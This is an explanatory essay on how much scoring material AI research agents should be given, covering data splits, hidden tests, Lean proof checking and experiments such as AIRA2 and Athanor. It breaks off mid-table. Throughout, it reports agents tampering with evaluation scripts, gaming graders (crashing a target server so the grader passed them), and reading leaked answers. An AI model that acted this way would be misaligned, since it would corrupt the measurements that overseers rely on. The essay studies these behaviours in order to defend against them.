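# What an AI research agent should be allowed to see, and which evaluation criteria to keep from it

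## What a research agent can see, and how its score can mislead

An AI research agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan, write and run experiments over many steps, without a person directing each one. The tools usually include a shell for running commands and a code editor, and often the web. Most agents that researchers have studied work on problems where a program can score the result, such as training a more accurate classifier, speeding up an algorithm, or improving the software around another AI model. The agent tries something, gets a score, and uses it to decide what to try next.

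A research agent needs data and feedback to improve its work. Feedback is whatever it learns about an attempt, from one bit (better or not) up to every marked answer. But material that helps an agent improve its work can also help it raise the score without improving anything, and the risk grows the more closely the material is related to the marking. The people who build agents and benchmarks therefore have to decide what to show and what to hold back, and they have chosen quite differently.

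### One run, step by step

In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) reduced the loop to three files. A person writes the instructions in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains a small language model and its training code. `prepare.py` loads the data and computes the score, and Karpathy marks it "do not modify". In each round, the agent reads the code, changes something in `train.py`, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then receives one number, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the number improved and discards it otherwise. It can run about twelve rounds an hour, or a hundred in a night.

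The agent can see almost everything in this setup, including the scoring code. The safeguard against editing that code is a written request not to. The score that guides the agent's search is also the one a person sees in the morning.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a Meta agent from which far more is hidden. Before the search starts, they split the labelled examples at random. Eighty per cent become training data, which the agent may use freely, including the labels. Ten per cent become development data (many papers call this the validation, search or public set). The agent gets scores on this data while it works but never sees the labels. They use the last ten per cent after the search to choose which candidate to submit. The reported result comes from held-out data, also called the test or private set, which is used only to judge the work. When the agent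 hands in a solution, a separate program runs it in a separate sandbox (a closed computing environment) and returns only the score.

### Four permissions

Besides the training and development data, an agent could see six things during a run: the held-out inputs (the questions without the answers), the answer key (the correct labels, solutions or hidden tests used for marking), the code that turns the agent's output into a score, the scores themselves, the web, and the records of other runs.

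"Visible" is too imprecise a word for any of these items, because a designer can separately allow an agent to read an item, change it, query it for a score, or just know that it exists. The table shows the usual permissions, with "disputed" where designers disagree.

| | Read | Change | Query for a score | Know that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Often yes: cleaning and adding examples is part of the work | Of little use, since a model can memorise it | Yes |
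| Development data | Disputed: everything, inputs only, or nothing | No: deleting the hard items would raise the score | Yes, this is its purpose | Yes |
| Held-out inputs | Only where the agent must hand in predictions | No | Not while the work goes on | Usually |
| Answer key | No | No | Indirectly: every score compares an attempt with a key | Easy to guess |
| Scoring code | Disputed | No | Yes, by running it on development data | Yes |
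| Scores | Its own, in more or less detail | No: a forged entry could decide which candidate wins | Does not apply | Yes |
| The web | Disputed | Few tasks need the agent to post anything | Only through public leaderboards | Yes |
| Records of other runs | Disputed | Adding its own record, at most | Other runs' scores answer queries the agent never made | Disputed |

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates reading held-out data from changing the evaluation, using two independent switches. One controls whether the agent's training code may open the held-out files. The other controls whether the score comes from the evaluation script in the agent's workspace or from a clean copy outside it. When the clean copy is used, the agent can still edit its own script, but the edits don't affect the score. Scripted attacks confirmed that closing one route leaves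 the other open.

An agent can also query data that it cannot read. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) keep the development examples out of the agent's workspace. The agent can reach them only through a scoring entry point that returns a number or a single bit. *MLE-bench* (2024) allows a more limited query. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that MLE-bench turns 75 contests from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle into an offline test for agents. Human contestants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. Agents in MLE-bench can check as often as they like whether a submission is valid, using a local server that returns no score.

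Knowledge without access is the least familiar of the four permissions. The scoring criteria are whatever defines a good result, whether that is the metric, the tests, the rubric or the scoring code, and a designer can describe them to the agent while withholding the code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns the objective, the constraints, what each metric means, the time limits and the budget, but the evaluator's source code stays private. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the experimenters told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the visible rows would not help on it, then did the final scoring themselves.

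Some items are hard to classify. Held-out inputs can help an agent recover hidden answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes a way to reconstruct labels from accuracy scores that works only for someone who has the inputs. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a partial remedy: the host runs the agent's finished program itself, after giving every case a new identifier and shuffling the order of the input fields, so that the program cannot recognise a case by its name or position. Feedback can also reveal the answers. In the first of the *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* studies, the report on failed items included the expected answers, and the experimenters had to remove them for the second.

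LabFactory's agents may download public packages, data and model weights from the web, and its designers concede that the set-up does not guarantee that these don't overlap with the evaluation samples. Designers disagree more openly about how much an agent should see of other runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues let parallel agents build on each other's solutions through a shared database. Ai and colleagues block an agent from reading any other task's results and have a separate controller choose which earlier work it receives.

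### The task, stated formally

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, write the agent's task as four things, $(M_0, O, E_{dev}, E_{test})$. $M_0$ is the starting material, typically a codebase with its data, which the agent may inspect and modify. $O$ is the objective, which defines what counts as better. $E_{dev}$ and $E_{test}$ are two evaluators that apply the same objective to different evidence, and they return the scores $S_{dev}$ and $S_{test}$. Over a run the agent produces a set of candidates, $A$. The goal is to return

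$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M' \in A} S_{test}(M')$$

on condition that the agent makes its research decisions without using $E_{test}$ to guide them. In words: of everything the agent produced, find the candidate with the best held-out score, while looking only at development scores.

The agent can only pick the candidate $\hat{M}$ with the highest $S_{dev}$. That score may overstate how well $\hat{M}$ performs by $S_{dev}(\hat{M}) - S_{test}(\hat{M})$, the generalisation gap, which matters to someone who wants to know how good the result is. The agent may also have passed over a better candidate, $M^{*}$, leaving a shortfall of $S_{test}(M^{*}) - S_{test}(\hat{M})$, which matters to someone who only wants the best available model.

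Comparing gains on the development and held-out problems is safer than comparing final scores, because two sets of problems are rarely equally hard. One task from Jin and colleagues was to improve the software around a command-line agent, with 36 problems for development and 53 held out. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, finished at 75.00% on the development problems and 71.70% on the held-out ones, a gap of about three points. The starting software had scored 58.33% and 69.81%, so the development score rose by nearly 17 points and the held-out score by less than two, the equivalent of one extra problem out of 53.

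Their own system, Arbor, slightly violates the condition. It checks each candidate on $E_{test}$ before adopting it as the new best version, and later attempts start from whatever passed. Each check leaks a little held-out information into the search, and the final held-out score is the best of several evaluations. AIRA2 uses an extra split to avoid this, with one hidden set to pick the winner and another to measure it.

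### Tampering, leakage and adaptive overfitting

The development score and the held-out score can part in three ways, and each depends on a different permission.

An agent tampers with its score by altering the program that computes or reports it, so that the score no longer reflects the work. This requires permission to change the program. An agent can also exploit a flaw in the program without changing it, which Hamin and Edelman call "grader gaming" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one of their examples, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular vulnerability, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the grader passed them. An agent can come across such a flaw without seeing the scoring code, though reading the code presumably helps it find one faster.

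Leakage requires read access to a source that contains answers, such as a file in the workspace, a web page, a carelessly written failure report or another run's records. The answers can then reach the agent or the model it is training. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination", which includes both looking up a published walkthrough and installing a later version of the software in which the bug is already fixed.

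Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises a score by means that defeat the score's purpose, including tampering, gaming the grader and deliberately using leaked answers. An agent can do this without breaking a written rule. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a solution counts as cheating on an evaluation if it goes against the evaluator's intent, because that spoils the measurement.

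An agent needs only permission to query its score to overfit adaptively. It chooses each attempt based on earlier scores on the same data, so its work gradually comes to fit the quirks of that data. This can happen without the agent breaking a rule or seeing anything secret, so restricting access does little to prevent it. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents as designers of computer hardware, keeps the reference answers and the official simulator out of the agent's reach but still lists overfitting to visible feedback among the things an agent can do.

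All of these are cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reduces it to the model $M = G + \xi$, where the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. Anyone who picks the option with the largest measure therefore tends to pick one with a large error.

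### A thousand equal candidates

Under that model, an agent can overfit without any cheating. Suppose it makes a thousand independent candidate classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 70% on new items. The agent scores them all on the same 500 development items and keeps the one with the highest score.

An accuracy measured on 500 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

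or about two percentage points. Most candidates will therefore land between 66% and 74%. But the luckiest of a thousand draws lies, on average, a little over three standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to score about 76 to 77%. It got some 383 items right where its true ability predicts 350. On new items it falls back to about 70%, and the agent's apparent progress of six or seven points disappears.

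The winner's score depends less on the number of candidates than one might expect, and more on the number of items. The best of ten would score about 73%, and the best of a hundred (one night of Karpathy's loop) about 75%. With 5,000 items instead of 500, the best of a thousand would score only about 72%.

In this example the gap is large, but the shortfall is zero because there was nothing better to find. If one of the thousand were truly better, at 72%, it would have only one or two chances in a hundred of scoring highest, since it would have to beat the luckiest of the other 999. Noise of this kind hides real improvements as well as inflating the reported number.

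An agent's attempts, unlike the thousand candidates, are not independent of each other. Feldman and colleagues describe how much this can matter. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ items, the largest error grows at most like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When each choice may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from a hundred attempts to ten thousand multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by ten.

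Scores alone can reveal a lot about an answer key, however well the key itself is hidden. An agent could submit coin flips as answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, scoring 52% on one submission and 47% on another. If it reverses every submission that scored below half, each will agree with the key slightly more often than not. After 500 submissions, a majority vote among them will get roughly 79% of those questions right, but the same procedure will still be guessing on any new question. Nobody would do this by accident, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out the more effective attacks unwittingly. Heavily reused benchmarks have held up far better than they would in the worst case.

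Some argue that the agent should see its scoring criteria, because it cannot do good work towards a goal nobody has described to it. Others would keep the held-out data, the answer key and the scoring code out of the agent's reach, so that it can neither read nor alter them. A third group accepts that the agent needs scores, but would limit how many it gets and how much each one reveals. A fourth would let the agent see most of what helps it, but trust only the score its finished work gets on new material.

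## The case for showing the agent its scoring criteria

People who favor showing an agent its scoring criteria start by arguing that it learns little from a score alone. An agent that scores 62% knows that 38% of its answers failed, but not whether the program crashed, ran out of time or got the questions wrong. Each fault needs a different fix, so the agent has to guess which one to try.

Hiding the criteria can also make the score wrong. If a hidden test checks for something the task description never mentions, an agent can follow the description exactly and still fail. Secrecy also does little to protect a bad metric, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes can find a loophole without having read about it. On this view, if a metric works only while the agent can't see it, the designer should fix the metric instead of hiding it.

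The argument covers only reading the scoring code, not changing it.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, which has a frozen metric and a single editable file, gave its name to a pattern that others soon applied elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can work this way on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

Garry's List reproduces the record of one of Karpathy's runs, in which the agent tried 83 experiments and kept 15. One of the 15 halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, so that more updates fitted into the five minutes of training. An agent that didn't know about the time limit would have had little reason to try that. But the change may be useless in a training run that lasts for weeks. An agent that can see its criterion will optimise all of it, including the parts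 the designer picked for convenience.

Language models read text in tokens, which can be single letters or whole words. A model with a smaller vocabulary of tokens can make smaller errors per token without predicting the text any better. Karpathy closed this loophole by scoring bits per byte instead, so changing the vocabulary doesn't by itself improve the score. That left less reason to hide the scoring code from the agent.

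Scoring code that the agent can see still has to stay fixed. When Jin and colleagues set autoresearch as a task for their own system, they told the agent not to change `prepare.py`, especially parts such as the time budget, the number of evaluation tokens and the scoring function. An agent could improve its score by changing any of these, without building a better model. *TDAD* (2026) describes a loop with firmer protection, in which the evaluation script is read-only and has a checksum that changes if anyone edits the file. Claude Code received the full history of earlier experiments and made one change at a time to a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking working code. The loop kept 4 of 15 changes, and agents using the tool went from resolving 12% of software issues to 60%. The most useful change cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20. Each round used only 5 to 25 issues,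 so a single issue was worth at least four percentage points, and the true gain could be a good deal smaller.

In the loop described in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents see crashes and failed runs as well as measurements, and use them to decide what to propose next. The loop improved all three of the training recipes it started from. The pattern also worked in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, where the winning program did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that engineers had refined by hand for months. That program has replaced the pipeline in the live application. It's hard to tell how much of these gains came from the agents seeing their criteria and how much from the sheer number of attempts.

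### Proof checkers

Mathematics provides the clearest case for showing an agent its scoring criteria. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker verifies that every step follows from the axioms. If the formal statement is right and the proof passes, the theorem is true, barring a bug in the checker (Lean has had one), and that is nearly everything the mathematician wanted. In most research tasks, the score covers only a sample of what matters, such as a classifier's accuracy on 500 test images rather than on every image it will process.

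Repeated attempts are therefore harmless. A proof that passes after 999 rejected attempts is as valid as one that passes the first time, whereas the highest-scoring of a thousand equally accurate classifiers looks better than it is because of luck. The agent can read the checker's source code, run it as often as it likes and study every error message without risking adaptive overfitting.

"Nearly" is needed because mathematicians also want to understand a proof. But the organisers of Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accept any correct solution that passes an automatic judge, and say they aren't trying to measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

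AI developers used Lean heavily in 2026. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how the model found new results on ten problems and then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI later took 17 hours to verify its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that the same job would take people 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and 800 per page of research.

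In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. That is encouraging, but if Lean code made no difference, all three would still fall among the papers without it about one time in six.

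The weak point is the formal statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes it. A person has to judge whether it matches what the mathematician meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. That mistake would only waste an agent's time, since no proof of a false statement will pass. A statement that is too easy does more harm. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* presents a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, but its details restrict it to primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts the proof.

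Reading a formal statement carefully doesn't always show whether it is right, since its meaning depends on the definitions it uses. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement rests on some 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. It argues that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list doesn't leave out a group, because a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a faulty definition that lets too much in.

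Other gaps are easy to spot once somebody looks. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but readers could assume so when they see "checked in Lean". Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

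*Comparator* is a program that judges Lean proofs. A person writes the theorem in one file and leaves the proof blank, and the agent supplies a proof in a second file. The program checks that the agent has proved the same theorem using only permitted axioms. The agent can read the criterion and test proofs against it without limit, but can't change it. Because the statement is public, any mathematician who reads it may also notice that it is the wrong theorem.

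### When hidden tests are wrong

Few research goals come with a checker as complete as Lean's. Programmers rely on tests, which cover only some of what a program should do, and coding benchmarks usually hide their tests from the agent.

SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Some of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

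OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI picked these because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this way.

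OpenAI describes two kinds of fault in detail, and both caused tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem from Pylint, a code-checking tool, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three, so models fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. Another 5.1% had various other faults. OpenAI does not report any tests that accepted incorrect work, but its audit was unlikely to find them because it covered problems that a model kept failing.

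The unstated requirements also favoured models that had already seen the answer. A problem from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never seen the release notes would have had to guess the name.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests again rejected correct work, and tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of the tasks, low coverage was the fault human reviewers named most often. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, put the figure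 at 4.1%.

It is less clear that showing agents the tests is the right remedy. An agent that could read the Pylint test would have seen the function name and used it, but adding the name to the description would have worked as well. Where tests cover little of the job, reading them would show the agent which parts go unchecked. The audits most directly support showing the tests to reviewers, since the engineers found the faults by reading the tests alongside the descriptions.

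A decent reply is that three engineers per problem had already looked for mismatches between descriptions and tests in 2024, and dozens still got through. Only the tests fully specify what earns a pass, so an agent working from a summary may aim for something slightly different. ImpossibleBench, which measures how often coding models cheat, also found that hiding the tests lowers honest performance.

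### The Athanor campaign

The most generous large experiment so far concerns post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to a team of four agents, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with a server of eight GPUs. The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small raw model, and worked for 104 hours. Their one-sentence goal was to raise the model's score as high as possible on a development suite of six tasks, covering mathematics, logic puzzles, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step action. The agents could train on public data but could not get help from a stronger model, and no human gave them research advice.

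Each evaluation an agent requested returned the score on every task and all of the model's marked answers, for about 3,800 items. The team requested 255 full evaluations. Agents could also read each other's files and results, read web pages, and see the development scores of three reference models. The evaluator was a frozen copy that ran outside their sandboxes, where they could not alter it.

After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues scored the team's model on six held-out tasks that matched the campaign's tasks but used different material. The reference in the last row is the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions.

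| | Development suite | Held-out suite |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen's own version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model gained 51.4 points on the development suite and 39.0 on the held-out suite. Qwen's version gained 50.6 and 38.7 over the same starting point, so the smaller held-out gain seems to reflect points being harder to gain on that suite rather than overfitting. (The comparison would mislead if Qwen's developers had themselves overfitted to the development benchmarks, which are public.) On both suites, the agents' model beat Qwen's at coding and multi-step action, and lost to it at logic and mathematics.

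The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They first fine-tuned the raw model on public examples of worked reasoning, which took the best model in the winning line to 49.7. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers, raised the score to 61.7. Averaging the weights of different agents' models raised it to 65.5, and training the merged models further on their own correct answers raised it to 66.1. These scores were measured under the agents' rules. The 67.3 comes from Zhou and colleagues, who later remeasured the model with a longer limit on answers.

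The marked answers helped one agent diagnose a problem at hour 10, just after its fine-tuned model scored 49.7. The agent examined every answer that had hit the length limit. In coding, 331 of 351 such answers had got stuck repeating themselves, as had 238 of 292 in logic. In mathematics only 46 of 486 had, so the model was mostly taking too long. The repetition came from the way the evaluator generated answers. On five of the six tasks it always chose the model's most likely next token, which tended to cause loops. Reinforcement learning chose tokens partly at random, which rarely caused loops, so the training never penalised them.

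The agent stopped its training run and rewrote the code to generate a quarter of the practice answers the way the evaluator did. A looping answer now scored zero alongside better answers to the same problem, and the model learned to avoid looping. In the training job's own checks, loops fell from 86 to 18. The model scored 57.3 on the next full evaluation, though that result also reflected a rebuilt set of practice problems. The other three agents copied the change within hours. Zhou and colleagues point out that a record of scores alone would not have shown the cause.

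The agents' model still matched Qwen's overall when a later remeasurement picked tokens partly at random on every task, so the overall result can't be explained by the agent fitting the model to a quirk of the evaluator. The first held-out scores couldn't rule that out, because the same evaluator produced them with the same quirk. Diagnosing a problem also didn't always let the agents fix it. They could see that their models hit the length limit on large logic puzzles, and they trained them on their shortest correct solutions, but the share of logic answers that hit the limit stayed between 17% and 19%.

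The organisers accidentally produced some evidence for disclosure. They had decided beforehand that the team's result would be its best submission, but left this rule out of the agents' documents. For nearly 16 hours the agents occasionally looked at each other's files, but left no notes for each other and took none of each other's models. Then the operator told them the rule. The first agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and by the end the team had made 57 such transfers. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the work of several agents. By then they also had better models to share, so the rule may not account for all of the change.

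The search slightly inflated its own scores. The agents evaluated 23 of their best models more than once, and for 19 the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was only 0.4 points, partly because the development suite was large. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, with no second team that saw only scores. Their result shows that agents can study thousands of marked answers and still make progress that carries over to new questions, but not how much slower the agents would have been without those answers.

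Even this design withheld a lot from the agents. They could see which development items Qwen's model got right, but not its answers. Nobody told them that a held-out suite existed. A filter outside their sandboxes removed training examples that overlapped with either suite, and the agents could see only how many rows it had removed. Afterwards, Zhou and colleagues scanned all the text that entered the agents' sessions and found no held-out item, though they could not fully scan 47 of the 108 datasets behind the winning model. The agents had spent four days with the marked answers to the development questions, so the score of 67.3 on those questions could partly reflect familiarity. The held-out score of 48.2 is more convincing because the agents had no chance to prepare for that suite.

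## The case for sealing the test data and the scoring

Even the Athanor campaign, which gave its agents thousands of marked answers, kept the held-out suite secret and the evaluator out of reach. People who favour sealing would treat the development data the same way. They think an agent should know its goal, but should neither hold the labels used to mark its work nor compute its own score.

Sealing the scoring guards against cheating and against the honest mistakes agents make when they mark their own work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent in a Kaggle contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The agent wrote its own code to compute the log loss, an error measure on which zero is perfect. The code stored the correct labels as text, such as `winner_model_b`, but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function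 found no matches and returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. The search then treated an unremarkable model as the best candidate, and no later candidate could beat its perfect score.

### Agents that marked their own work

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents lose by relying on their own scores. They ran several agents on 22 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. The agents scored each candidate solution by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the labelled examples into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, then repeating until each part has served as the test. They used the average score to guide their search and submitted the candidate with the highest average. An attempt succeeded if the submission would have won a Kaggle medal.

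AIDE, the leading agent at the time, gave itself higher and higher scores over the 24 hours, while its true medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues' agents kept improving for longer. In a 90-hour experiment, one of them reached a medal rate of about 53%, which then fell while the score it gave itself kept rising.

They then picked the candidate with the best test score from each finished search, instead of the one the agent had chosen. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using test scores to guide the whole search as well raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points. For two of the four agents, changing the final pick alone achieved all of that larger gain, and for the other two it achieved more than 60%. The agents had mostly found good candidates but did not select them. Submitting an agent's top three candidates and counting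 the best one gained about ten points.

These figures overstate what better marking could recover, because Toledo and colleagues chose each candidate by the same test score that decided its medal.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Several of the same researchers, most of them at Meta, built AIRA2 partly to fix this problem. Its scoring procedure, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, hides the labels for two tenths of the labelled examples from the agent. One tenth is used to guide the search and the other to choose the winner. The procedure is consistent because every candidate in every repeat run is scored on the same split, so none can get ahead by drawing easier examples.

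The agent can set aside some of its own 80% for experiments, but scores it computes itself don't affect the search. The program managing the search runs each candidate in a separate container with the same software and its own GPU. It scores the candidate on both hidden parts and on the real test set, but passes on only the score from the first hidden part.

This protection takes away a fifth of even an honest agent's labelled data, which could hurt where examples are scarce. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not retrain the winner on the full set afterwards. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each new task, although the researchers expect that agents could do this.

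To find out how much the procedure helped, they removed it and let the agents score themselves again, as in the 2025 experiments. The test covered 30 Kaggle contests, with three runs planned for each. They measured success by percentile rank, the place a submission would have taken on the contest's leaderboard:

$$P = 100 \times \frac{N - R}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $R$ the submission's position, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0.

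| Average percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| With it, but only one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The standard errors are around four points. These averages, from the paper's main table, show a gain from the procedure of 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. The paper's text gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4, without explaining the difference.

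The effect is large on either set of figures. After 24 hours, removing the procedure reduced performance as much as taking away seven of the eight GPUs, and after 72 hours it reduced performance more. Agents that scored themselves did not improve during the last two days of computing.

After 72 hours, 61.1% of runs with the procedure had earned at least a bronze medal, against 47.5% without it. For gold medals, the shares were 36.7% with it and 32.7% without, a difference well within the margin of error. The procedure seems to have helped runs that would have gone badly wrong more than it improved the best ones, as you would expect if it mainly kept false scores, like the perfect 0.0, from misdirecting a search.

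### Secrecy or consistency

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from hiding information from the agent, because removing the procedure changed the split, the scoring code, the agent's access to labels and the final choice all at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues didn't try a version that kept a fixed split and an outside scorer but let the agent read the labels.

Secrecy plays only a small part in their own explanation. They attribute the decline in long runs to noise, rather than to overfitting as earlier researchers had. Lucky splits and faulty scoring code steered the search toward candidates that only seemed better. Their evidence is that test performance kept rising under the new procedure, even when they chose the winner by the same score that had guided the search. Choosing on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. They argue that if the agents had been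 overfitting to the search examples, choosing by the search score should have done more and more harm as the search went on.

This rules out severe overfitting, but not a mild kind that slows progress without reversing it. It is also weak evidence about what would happen if agents could read the labels, because these agents saw only scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

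The timing supports their explanation. Adaptive overfitting builds up over many attempts, so any gap it causes between the two versions should start small and widen. Although eight GPUs can get through a fair number of attempts in three hours, the gap was already 16.5 points by then and grew only to 19.7 after 72 hours.

A little arithmetic shows why consistency helps even when nothing is secret. Suppose one classifier is right 70% of the time and another 71%. If each is scored on its own random 500 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

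$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.71 \times 0.29}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points, and the better classifier comes out ahead only about 64% of the time. If both face the same 500 examples, much of the luck cancels out, because a hard example tends to be hard for both. Suppose that on 5% of examples exactly one of them is right. The standard error then falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 - 0.01^2}{500}} \approx 0.010$$

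and the better classifier wins about 84% of the time. A search makes this kind of comparison at every step, so the difference adds up.

In theory, cross-validation should have been less noisy than AIRA2's fixed split, because it tests each candidate on every labelled example rather than a tenth of them, but the agents wrote their own validation code and the splits could change between candidates. A fixed split is more exposed to adaptive overfitting, but AIRA2 showed little sign of it in 72 hours.

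Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, provide separate evidence that noise alone can stall a search. They ran 1,030 searches with seven methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, stored notes or surrounding software while leaving the model unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some of the candidate instructions did help, and the best of a hundred scored more than three points above what luck would explain. But running two candidates once each and comparing their scores identified the better one 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

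In the same work, Zeng and colleagues re-examined the largest gains reported on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Often the sentence just made answers fit the only format the grader accepted. Once they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Hiding the grader's code wouldn't have prevented this, because an agent could find such a sentence from scores alone. More consistent scores from a bad grader would only help the agent find it faster.

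*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, added Hidden Consistent Evaluation to the system from the 2025 experiments, which then proposed 15 changes at each step. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, picking one of the 15 at random led to an average of 0.684. Running all 15 and keeping the one with the best development score gave 0.748, and keeping the one with the best test score gave 0.759. Choosing by development score therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement over random choice that choosing by test score did. That suggests the development score had become a good guide, although Foster and colleagues didn't run the same comparison without the procedure, and their team overlaps with AIRA2's.

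Most of AIRA2's gain probably came from taking the scoring out of the agent's control and doing it the same way every time. Hiding the labels is still worthwhile, because an agent that can read them may train on them, perhaps only to get more data, and that makes the development score worthless. Athanor's organisers let their agents read the answers, but in place of hiding them used a filter that kept those questions out of the training data.

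### Two locks

Atinafu and Cohen measured how well an outside scorer and blocked files work, separately and together, on three small machine-learning tasks: judging credit risk, classifying images and detecting the sentiment of sentences. A scripted attacker tried to alter the evaluation script and to read the held-out files during training. They ran the attacker 120 times under each arrangement with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both.

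| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
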